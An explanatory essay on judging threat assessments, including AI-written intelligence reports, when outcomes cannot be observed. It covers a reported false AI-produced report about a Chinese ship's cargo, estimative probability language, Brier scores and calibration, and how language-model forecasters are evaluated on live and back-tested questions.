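# Checking AI-written threat assessments when the truth cannot be observed

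## Threat assessments and why their accuracy often cannot be observed

A threat assessment is a written judgement of how likely or how serious a danger is, with the evidence and reasoning behind it. Intelligence services write them about attacks, weapons programmes and the plans of foreign governments, and police forces and companies write them too. Their readers usually cannot observe the danger themselves. *AI and Expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence work as delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles, so both rely on other people to observe and interpret these things for them.

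Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have begun to do some of that interpreting. Readers would like to know whether the assessor (the person, team or language model that produces the judgement) was careful or careless. Often, though, nobody ever observes the ground truth, the fact against which the judgement could be scored.

### The Chinese ship and the CIA's first AI-written report

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, describes a false intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

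As Ynet relayed the story, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had provided on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report and sent it out. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation, when they discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding.

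This account rests on anonymous sources, and some parts have more sources than others. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four people told CNN the military moved to intercept, two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. A single source supplied the two most alarming phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer its questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs US forces in the region, gave no immediate reply. CNN also could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so outside readers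 cannot check the unnamed officials' claim that the assessment was false.

The second use of AI deserves as much attention as the first because it made a chatbot's answer look like a finished product, in a format that military readers are used to trusting, without adding any evidence. According to CNN's sources, the officials caught the mistake by looking into where the report came from, without anyone having opened a container. They had no common procedure to follow because, as Hindustan Times notes from the same CNN story, the US government has no single set of standards for verifying what such tools produce. One source told CNN that this was not the only such "hallucination" (plausible but false output from an AI system) in the intelligence community.

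More reports of this kind are on the way. On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts of the speech differ on how much the AI did alone. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no humans were involved, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), which draws on the speech directly, says only that the agency used AI to generate a report for the first time. This weaker claim is safer to rely on, and it leaves open the possibility that a human chose the question and checked the answer. Ellis also promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but in the same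 sentence he described it drafting key judgements, which is a large part of that thinking. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by the summer the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was arguing that the agency could not wait for a risk-free way to adopt the technology.

### The parts of an assessment

Whether anyone can check an assessment depends on what it claims, and most assessments claim several things at once. Here is an invented one, about a port:

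*The group has bought four small boats. There is a serious possibility of an attack on the port. A boat that set out would have a one in three chance of getting past the harbour patrol. We hold these judgements with moderate confidence.*

The sentence about the boats is a claim of fact. It is true or false when the assessor writes it, and somebody knows which, even if only the seller. The sentence about an attack vaguely states the probability of an event. The attack will either happen or not, but neither outcome reveals how probable it was, so even a perfect record of what happened will not show whether the assessor had the odds right. The one-in-three figure is an unobservable rate, meaning a probability under stated assumptions, here that a boat sets out and that the patrol works as it does now. It can be a good or bad estimate even if no boat ever sails.

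The last sentence is about the evidence. In intelligence writing, a level of confidence rates the quality and quantity of the sources and the reasoning, and it is easily confused with likelihood. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who knows nothing about two rival generals may also give each a 50% chance of winning, but with very low confidence. The outcome would not reveal this difference in confidence. Saylor Academy's teaching text *Looking at the Fine Print* criticizes US intelligence estimates for sometimes attaching a confidence level to a flat statement about what Iran could or could not do, without giving a likelihood.

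Intelligence analysts have long distinguished what can be known from what cannot. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, from the 1960s, illustrates the distinction with a briefing officer who makes three statements about a reconnaissance photograph. The first, that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, is close to fact. The second, that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, is a judgement based on strong circumstantial evidence. Kent put its probability at about 90%, and a visitor to the base could confirm or refute it. The third is that the country will probably lengthen the runways "sooner or later". Kent thought this was literally unknowable, because the government in question may not have decided.

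### What "serious possibility" meant

Kent came to the subject after an embarrassing misunderstanding. In March 1951 the Board of National Estimates, the senior CIA body on which he sat, approved an estimate that called an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board what odds they had had in mind. Although they had all agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

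No invasion occurred. That outcome is four times as probable if the chance of invasion was 20% than if it was 80%, so it is some evidence for the lowest figure on the Board. It is not evidence for or against the estimate itself, because the sentence the Board approved was compatible with both figures.

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* offers broader evidence than the anecdote about one Board. It reports a survey answered by 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who rated 41 expressions on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of respondents answered within ten points of the most common answer. "Almost certainly" met that threshold (99% of analysts, 94% of policy officers), as did "probably" (90% and 86%). "Serious possibility" did not. The most common answer was 60 among analysts and 70 among policy officers, but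 only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy officers came within ten points of it, and the analysts' answers had two separate peaks. Policy officers generally read the expressions as meaning lower odds than analysts did, but their most common answer for this phrase was higher, so a writer could not rely on that pattern to adjust for the reader. Wark admits that the survey was informal and that collusion within offices or a supervisor's attitude may have influenced some replies. Neither seems likely to have caused the disagreement, and collusion in particular ought to make answers more alike.

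Kent proposed a table that matched phrases to odds. His first version gave separate odds to each of eleven phrases, but he dropped it because the data behind an estimate never justified such fine distinctions. His second version started from the numbers and had five steps. He also wanted assessors to use "possible" without any adjective, and only for things whose odds nobody could estimate. His opponents, whom he called the poets, replied that fixed definitions give language a bogus precision, and that many readers would take no notice of them anyway. Kent regretfully conceded the second point. The objection about precision has some force where the evidence is thin. But an assessor who means "somewhere between 20% and 60%" can write that, and readers can then hold the assessor to it, which they can't do with "serious possibility".

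US agencies now work under a seven-step scale of this kind, set out in the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. The directive also contains the quality standards that reviewers use to rate reports. The table shows the seven steps beside the nearest expressions from Kent's chart and Wark's survey.

| ICD 203 terms | ICD 203 range | Kent | Wark's respondents |
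|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | almost certainly not: 2–12% | some slight chance: 0–20% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | no separate step | not in the survey's consensus list |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | probably not: 20–40% | unlikely: 10–30% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | chances about even: 40–60% | may: 40–60% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% | probable: 63–87% | probably: 60–80% |
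| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | same step as "almost certain" | highly likely: 75–95% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain: 87–99% | almost certainly: 80–100% |

The directive's scale does not include "serious possibility". The directive also tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse the two. The official meanings have still changed over time. Kent listed "highly probable" as a synonym for "almost certain", but the directive puts it in a separate, lower range. "Unlikely" can now mean 45%, whereas most of Wark's respondents took it to mean about 20%. The scale also stops at 1%, so it has no word for a one in a thousand chance. This is a problem for threat assessment in particular, because even that small a chance of a catastrophe may matter a great deal.

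### Rewriting the sentence about the port

The statement "there is a serious possibility of an attack on the port" could not be checked just by adding a numerical probability. An editor would first have to decide what counts as an attack on the port.

The event comes first. A bomb at a berth is an attack. Is a drone over the cranes one, or ransomware in the booking system, or a boat that the patrol stops a mile out? Two honest people could watch the same year go by and disagree about whether the assessment came true. Then the period: without an end date the assessor can always answer "not yet", which was the trouble with Kent's briefing officer and his "sooner or later". The sentence also needs some agreed record that decides the matter, and it should state the conditions it takes for granted, because the port may react. With all that in place it might read:

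*If the harbour patrol stays at its present strength, there is a 15% chance that between 1 January and 31 December 2027 a boat belonging to the group will explode at one of the port's berths, according to the port authority's incident log.*

This version is duller and much longer, but it is specific enough to be wrong. The 15% is the only part that an editor cannot get from the original wording, which would fit 65% just as well. Kent could ask his colleagues what they had meant. When a language model wrote the sentence, the editor can ask the model, but its reply is new text, with no guarantee that it matches whatever produced the original.

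What happens in 2027 would not show whether the 15% was right either. If no boat explodes, an assessor who wrote 5% and one who wrote 30% will both feel vindicated. Telling them apart requires comparing the probabilities in many forecasts with how often the events happened. Analysts call a close match between the two calibration. Threat assessments often have too few known outcomes for this comparison.

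### Five ways ground truth goes missing

Some threat assessments can be checked, but only years after people have had to decide whether to rely on them. If an assessor writes in 2026 that a state will probably have a working warhead by 2035, the outcome may not be known until 2035, which is too late to help someone deciding in 2027 whether to trust that assessor. The delay is a bigger problem with language models than with people. A human analyst may still be working in 2035 and able to learn from the result, but developers replace their models within months, so the result will apply to a model that is no longer in use.

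Rare events produce too few outcomes to show which assessment is more accurate. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a major attack on a port at 1% a year and another puts it at 2%. The higher estimate doubles the expected damage and perhaps the budget for guards. The probability of twenty years without an attack is 0.99²⁰, about 0.82, if the first assessor is right, and 0.98²⁰, about 0.67, if the second is. Even with perfect observation, twenty quiet years would therefore favour the first assessor by only about 1.2 to 1, which is weak evidence. A quiet century would raise the ratio to about 2.8 to 1, but long before then the port, its enemies and their weapons would have changed so much that the early years would be barely relevant.

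Secrecy can also keep an assessor from learning the truth. Some of a government's officers know whether it has a hidden stock of nerve agent, but outsiders may not. Kent observed that states tend to guard most closely what analysts most want to know, so the gaps in the record are concentrated on the questions that matter. Inspectors can prove that a stock exists by finding it, but an empty warehouse proves little because the stock may be in another one. The assessor's own government may also keep the truth from the public. For example, someone in the US government may know what the Chinese ship was carrying, but CNN's readers do not.

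Acting on a warning can make it impossible to tell whether the warning was accurate. The port authority reads the 15% estimate and doubles the patrol, and the year passes without an explosion. Perhaps the group never meant to come, or perhaps it saw the new patrol boats and gave up, in which case the assessment was right and helped prevent an attack. The log would be the same in both cases. The assessor estimated the chance of an attack with the original patrol, and because the authority sensibly changed the patrol, no one can observe what would have happened without the change. The condition in the rewritten sentence keeps the forecast from being scored unfairly, but only by voiding it once the patrol changes. Track records can also mislead, because an assessor whose warnings move people to act may collect more apparent false alarms than one whom everybody ignores.

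The boat's one in three chance of getting past the patrol is harder to check because it is a rate. One attempt succeeds or fails, and either result is compatible with any rate strictly between zero and one. Even after a hundred attempts, an estimate of a one in three chance would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, and no real group makes a hundred attempts against a patrol that never learns. The port could stage drills with its own crews. The results would be informative, but they would measure how often those crews get through on drill days, not the real group's chance.

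Forecasts that look checkable can also contain unstated rates. If the group makes at most one attempt and any bomb that reaches the berth explodes, the 15% chance of an explosion there is the chance that the group tries, multiplied by the chance that its boat gets through if it does. A 45% chance of an attempt with a one in three chance of success gives 15%, and so does a 20% chance of an attempt with a three in four chance of success. The first forecast calls for work on the group's intentions and the second for a better patrol, but both would earn the same score whatever happened at the berth. A log of intercepted boats would help to distinguish them if the group tried often enough.

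### What an inspection could settle

The ship's cargo was the most tractable kind of hidden truth, a definite thing in a definite place that a trained person with bolt cutters could have identified. But finding out by force meant carrying out the boarding that the report was there to justify, and risking a fight between two nuclear powers to learn that the report was wrong. The hidden nerve agent and the boats in the port assessment are the same kind of case, because an inspector with enough access could settle the question.

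If the government had not yet decided whether to lengthen the runways in Kent's briefing, even a spy in the cabinet room could not have found out whether it would. Nobody can observe an attack that the doubled patrol may have prevented, either, and the one-in-three figure describes many attempts that nobody will make. An inspector who visited the port at the end of a quiet 2027 could count the boats, interview the guards and read the whole log, and still not know whether the chance of an explosion that year had been 15% or 2%.

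## Calibration and track records

A single quiet year at the port could not show whether 15% or 2% was the better forecast, but a few dozen such forecasts by the same assessor would, provided all the outcomes were known. A track record is an assessor's scored performance on past questions with known answers. Weather forecasters and bridge players build one quickly because they learn within hours or days whether they were right. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, name both groups as experts whose stated probabilities match events very closely.

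A scorer measures calibration by grouping forecasts by their stated probability and checking, for example, whether about 20% of the events given a 20% chance happened.

Calibration alone is a poor measure of a forecaster's usefulness. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred does, but needs no knowledge of any of them. A rival gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The rival is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won rather than 10%, but the rival's forecast is more useful to anyone who wants to know who the next pope will be.

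Forecasters call the ability to tell likely from unlikely events discrimination or resolution. Someone who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, shows none of it. If a police force knew that one in a hundred people on its watch list would attempt violence, it could write 1% beside every name. Those forecasts would be calibrated, but they wouldn't help officers decide whom to watch.

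### Ten ports and the Brier score

The Brier score measures both qualities together. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the conclave, the uniform 1% forecast scores 0.0099 and the list with front-runners scores 0.0085, so the more useful forecaster scores slightly better.

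Suppose that in January an analyst estimates, for each of ten ports, the chance that thieves will board a ship there that year. She gives five ports 20% and the other five 90%.

| Stated probability | Ports | Ports with a boarding | Observed frequency | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |

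The squares add up to 2.45, so her Brier score is 0.245. Statisticians split the score into three parts:

*Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error*

Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. She would have scored the same 0.24 by saying 40% for every port. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's observed frequency and the base rate. Both groups are 0.2 away from it, which gives 0.04, and the formula subtracts this because more resolution is better. Calibration error is the average squared distance between stated and observed frequencies. It is zero for the first group and 0.3² = 0.09 for the second, which averages to 0.045 over all ten ports. Her score is therefore 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.045 = 0.245.

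Her score is therefore slightly worse than if she had said 40% for every port, although she would have had to know the base rate in advance to do that. She did know something about which ports were riskier, because boardings were three times as common at the ports she thought dangerous. But her overconfidence worsened her score slightly more than that knowledge improved it. If she had said 60% where she said 90%, she would have scored 0.20. A manager who saw only the total might stop using her forecasts. Seeing the three parts might lead the manager to keep her and ask for less extreme numbers. Either decision would be hasty after ten forecasts, because one more boarding at a 90% port would have improved her score to 0.165.

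A track record is only useful if assessors have no reason to misstate what they believe. Suppose an assessor believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*. The expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The assessor can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so stating *p* gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

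Some obvious alternatives are not proper. If the scorer averaged the gaps without squaring them, an assessor who believed 30% would do best by saying 0%. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, gives forecasts of 1% and 49% the same score. Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure.

### Rare threats

If the true chance of a major attack on a port is 2% a year and the assessor says 1%, the error raises the expected Brier score by (0.02 − 0.01)², or 0.0001, from 0.0196 to 0.0197. This penalty is tiny, even though the assessor has understated the risk by half. Saying 40% when the true chance is 50% adds a penalty a hundred times as large, though few port authorities would change their plans over that difference.

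An average Brier score over mixed questions can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 50 questions with even odds and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no special knowledge of the even-odds questions scores about 0.125. One with moderate skill on the even-odds questions but no special knowledge of the rare events scores about 0.1, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. Someone choosing a threat assessor by average Brier score could easily pick the one who is worse at predicting rare events.

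How many forecasts would it take to find the assessor's mistake? Take 1% as the claim under test, accept a 5% risk of rejecting it if it is true, and ask for an 80% chance of rejecting it if the truth is 2%. With the normal approximation, the number of independent forecasts is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / 0.01]² ≈ 792

or about 800. That is forty ports for twenty years, with about eight attacks if the assessor is right and sixteen if the true rate is 2%. The approximation is rough with so few attacks, and an exact calculation asks for somewhat more. Testing 2% against an alternative of 1% takes nearly 1,000.

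The outcomes must also be independent, but attacks seldom are, because the same attackers may target several ports in one month. If the ports came in groups of ten and the outcomes within each group had a correlation of only 0.1, the number of forecasts needed would rise to about 1,500. A different scoring rule would not help much, because when every forecast is the same number, the count of attacks contains all the information the outcomes provide about that number's accuracy. This is true even of the main alternative, the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

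A short record can still expose a gross error. Suppose an assessor gives a 1% chance of attack in each of fifty forecasts, and five of the attacks happen. If the 1% figure were right, the chance of that would be below one in 5,000, so the assessor would need to explain the discrepancy. Fifty forecasts without an attack would do little to support the same assessor, just as twenty years without an attack at one port did little to favour 1% over 2%.

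### The Canadian record

Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 real intelligence forecasts about more common events than these. The forecasts came from reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves the Canadian government. In internal drafts, they gave each forecast a probability out of ten, such as 1/10 for the chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months. The numbers did not appear in the finished reports. Two outside experts then worked out what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

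The average Brier score was 0.074, made up of 0.240 for uncertainty, minus 0.182 for resolution, plus 0.016 for calibration error. The uncertainty is the same as for the ten ports, so the scores are comparable, and the Canadians did far better. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts.

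The remaining errors were mainly underconfidence. Events that the analysts thought likely happened more often than they said, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was greater for difficult questions and for those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts are in the habit of being cautious because they have to defend their judgements to sceptical managers and readers.

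They also tried correcting the forecasts afterwards by moving each one to a more extreme point on the unit's own scale. This cut the typical gap between stated and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But they chose the correction using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, and they warn other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records first. The correction also raised 75% to 90% and lowered 10% to 0%, which is a problem for threat assessment because readers would no longer be warned of a war that the unit had given a 10% chance.

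The selection of forecasts may also have biased the results. The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. About 16% of those had no number because the analyst had used a word such as "could" or "might", and about 20% of the numbered ones were too vague for anyone to tell whether they had come true. Counting the vague outcomes as partial or unknown raised the Brier score to 0.090, and treating the unnumbered forecasts as 50% raised it to 0.097, but both scores are still good. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study, started from 3,622 forecasts and converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 of them to numbers. It again found good calibration with underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics explained the result.

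This is good evidence that careful analysts can forecast political events about a year ahead, but it is little evidence about how well they forecast rare threats. An uncertainty of 0.240 means that the events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time, and the analysts' scale had no step between 0% and 10%, so they could not have written 1% or 2%. The study also left out conditional forecasts, such as "If a boat sets out, it has a one in three chance of getting past the patrol", which were 15% of all the judgements.

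### Language models on live questions

A live test asks about events that have not happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a live test that compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates the rest from databases. In an early set, about half of all questions came from a single database of armed conflict, a subject fairly close to threat assessment. Most of those used a template to ask whether conflict in some region would increase.

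The gap in forecasting accuracy between language models and superforecasters has closed quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had already overtaken the median member of the public but still trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the difference at 0.017 and projected parity for November 2026, with a wide margin of error. By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

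"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested whether Cassi's system was as accurate as the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, it got p-values from 0.14 to 0.16. These results don't show a difference in accuracy, but a longer test might still find one.

The superforecasters' predictions used in the comparison are also old. The institute last collected them in 2024, and the newest models have answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for its estimate of each question's difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with human performance at a single point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the institute concedes that its extrapolation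 grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids this weakness by asking bots and human forecasters the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points a question, which is too small relative to the variation between questions to be evidence of an advantage (p = 0.935). They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

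Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer round. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the best systems' good result does not extend to language models in general. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, estimates that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. An analyst who types a question into a chatbot, as the one at Special Operations Command did, should not assume it is as accurate as a system built for tournaments.

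Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in the seasonal contest, which has hundreds of entrants. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans, but by August he thought they were close. He works with one of the companies that enter AIs in such contests.

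Winning a contest is weaker evidence of skill than a high average over many rounds. Paleka and colleagues point out that a prize for first place rewards bold forecasts. A forecaster who assumes one result of a presidential election, and answers every related question accordingly, will fail badly half the time and has an excellent chance of winning the other half. The Brier score is proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but doing so may not give them the best chance of winning. With hundreds of entrants, the winner's score probably overstates their skill even if nobody gambled on purpose.

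The models have yet to show a clear advantage over crowds. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about one million resolved questions, in which crowd forecasts generally matched observed frequencies but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. ForecastBench gives its entrants the market price on market questions. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), calculated that by 11 August none of 527 forecasters had beaten that price after allowing for the number of tests, and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

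A system that copied a prediction market's price would look as skilled as the crowd while adding no information. Paleka and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to measure how much a model improves on the crowd. This matters for threat assessment because a secret weapons programme has no market price to copy.

Conditional questions are another gap. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but would not say whether the models had yet reached the level of an average smart person. Many figures in a threat assessment are conditional, so for now the live results are better evidence for a model's forecast of whether an attack will happen than for its estimate of what would happen if someone tried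 one.

### Back-tests on past events

Because live tests are slow, a developer can run a back-test instead, giving the model only what was knowable at some past date and asking about events that have happened since. Hindustan Times describes start-ups tuning their bots this way on snapshots of old data. Published claims also rest on back-tests. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reports a system that scored 71.0 on 400 past ForecastBench questions, against 70.9 for the superforecaster median, on an index where higher is better. Nearly matching superforecasters on a back-test is weaker evidence than doing so on a live test, because information from after the chosen date can reach the model in several ways.

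When a model is tested on past events, the outcomes may already be in its training data. Developers publish knowledge cutoff dates as guidance for users but do not guarantee them. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They admit that this could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. The only firm limit is the model's release date, and a developer who uses only questions from after that date has far fewer events to test on.

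Keeping later information out of search results is harder. Web pages can change while keeping their original dates, and a sidebar or a comment can reveal what happened next. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page dated January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize its subject would win in October. Even an unchanged page can leak information through its rank, because today's search engine chooses which old pages to show. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Those results would have given a large hint to a model asked to assess the danger of a pandemic as of 2018.

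The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. One set in a widely used study contained only questions that had been settled by January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The answer had to be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set had been settled early like this, and that at least 10% of another set were trivial for a similar reason. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the time of the test.

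Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related fault, because newspapers cover what happened and seldom report that nothing did. One such set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy on the set's yes-or-no questions by exploiting shortcuts in them. A back-test on terrorist attacks would be especially prone to this fault, since attacks produce thousands of articles and abandoned plans produce almost none.

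These leaks mostly make a model look better than it is, so a poor back-test result is more informative than a good one. However, Paleka and colleagues do not prove that closing them would lower any published score.

### Measuring accuracy "for the first time"

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that AI makes analytic accuracy measurable "for the first time in history". It was written by people who build the kind of intelligence programme it recommends. In such a programme, human analysts make the judgements, and software records each one in structured form as it is made. Nobody may revise a judgement later. Once events show whether it was right, the system scores it with a method such as the Brier score.

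Mandel and Barnes used human coders and a nine-point scale to score forecasts that analysts had begun writing in 2005. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community paid for between 2011 and 2015, which had hundreds of questions and used the Brier score to decide the winner. American intelligence staff were already betting on outcomes in classified prediction markets by 2010, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*.

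The Cipher Brief essay is right that most agencies have not scored their judgements. But Mandel and Barnes give mostly non-technical reasons for this: analysts seldom express judgements as numbers, agencies do not routinely follow up on outcomes, and some people may be apprehensive about what the scores would show. An agency could have fixed the first two with a spreadsheet. AI plausibly reduces the work involved, because software can record far more judgements than a busy analyst would write down, along with the reasoning behind them. The essay is more careful later, where it says that the system does not in itself make analysts more accurate and that a long track record is still to come.

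An agency with thousands of recorded judgements would probably also want software to look up the outcomes, which would introduce errors. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one search-based method. Such errors hardly matter for events that happen half the time, but they can distort the recorded rate of rare events. Suppose that 1% of ports are attacked each year, and that the software misrecords 1% of the attacked ports and 1% of the others. It would miss very few attacks, but it would also record almost as many false attacks as there were real ones, giving a recorded rate of 1.98%. An assessor who had correctly said 1% would appear to have underestimated the risk by about half.

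## Judging unanswerable questions by answerable ones

An assessor's estimate that a boat has a one in three chance of getting past the harbour patrol can't be checked, because nobody will ever see the true figure. But the assessor can have a track record on similar questions whose answers are known or soon will be, such as how many crews got through in drills at other ports. Readers can use these proxy questions to decide how far to trust the assessor on the boat question.

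### The argument and its premises

Reasoning from proxies to the real question, the target, takes three premises:

1. The assessor did well on the proxy questions.
2. The proxy questions resemble the target in whatever makes such questions hard.
3. The assessor works the same way on both.

Suppose a language model has estimated the results of forty drills very well, and the port authority now wants its estimate for the real group. If all three conditions hold, that estimate deserves weight, but scores can establish only the first condition.

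The drills cover the same subject as the target question, but the crews who took part went home afterwards instead of studying the patrol and adapting. The real group can watch the patrol for a year and change its plan. If it learns that the authority expects boats, it may send a lorry. An assessor that is excellent at predicting people who aren't trying to defeat its predictions can still be poor at predicting people who are.

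Answerable questions can also be a poor guide to unanswerable ones if they look less far ahead. Following the news closely helps someone forecast next month's events, but it helps much less with a forecast for 2035. The same can be true if the answerable questions concern more common events. The Canadian analysts' good record, for instance, came from forecasting events much more common than a major attack.

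Memorised answers undermine the third premise. If the model's training data included reports on the forty drills, the model may have recalled the results, but it has no results to recall for the real group. The same leakage spoils back-tests. Drills with unpublished results make better proxies, and drills that nobody has run yet are better still.

Drawing a conclusion from a bad result requires fewer assumptions than drawing one from a good result. If the proxy questions are easier than the target question in all these respects and the assessor still fails them, there is little reason to trust it on the target question.

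### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, formerly of Delft University of Technology, turned the proxy argument into a procedure for combining experts' judgments. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the procedure as the best known of its kind and fairly demanding.

An analyst first collects calibration questions, also called seed questions, from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends questions about the future over those about the past, and distinguishes questions in the target's field from those in a neighbouring one.

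Each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every seed and target question. The expert is saying there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile, a 45% chance that it is between the 5th and 50th, a 45% chance that it is between the 50th and 95th, and a 5% chance that it is above the 95th.

The analyst then counts how many of the true values fell into each of these four intervals. With *N* seed questions, *s* for the share of true values in an interval and *p* for the share the expert claimed, the gap between them is

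*D* = 2*N* × the sum over the four intervals of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

The calibration score is the probability of a gap at least as large as *D* if the expert's percentiles were right. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means that the counts are close to what the percentiles imply, and a score near 0 means that such a large gap would be very unlikely if the percentiles were right.

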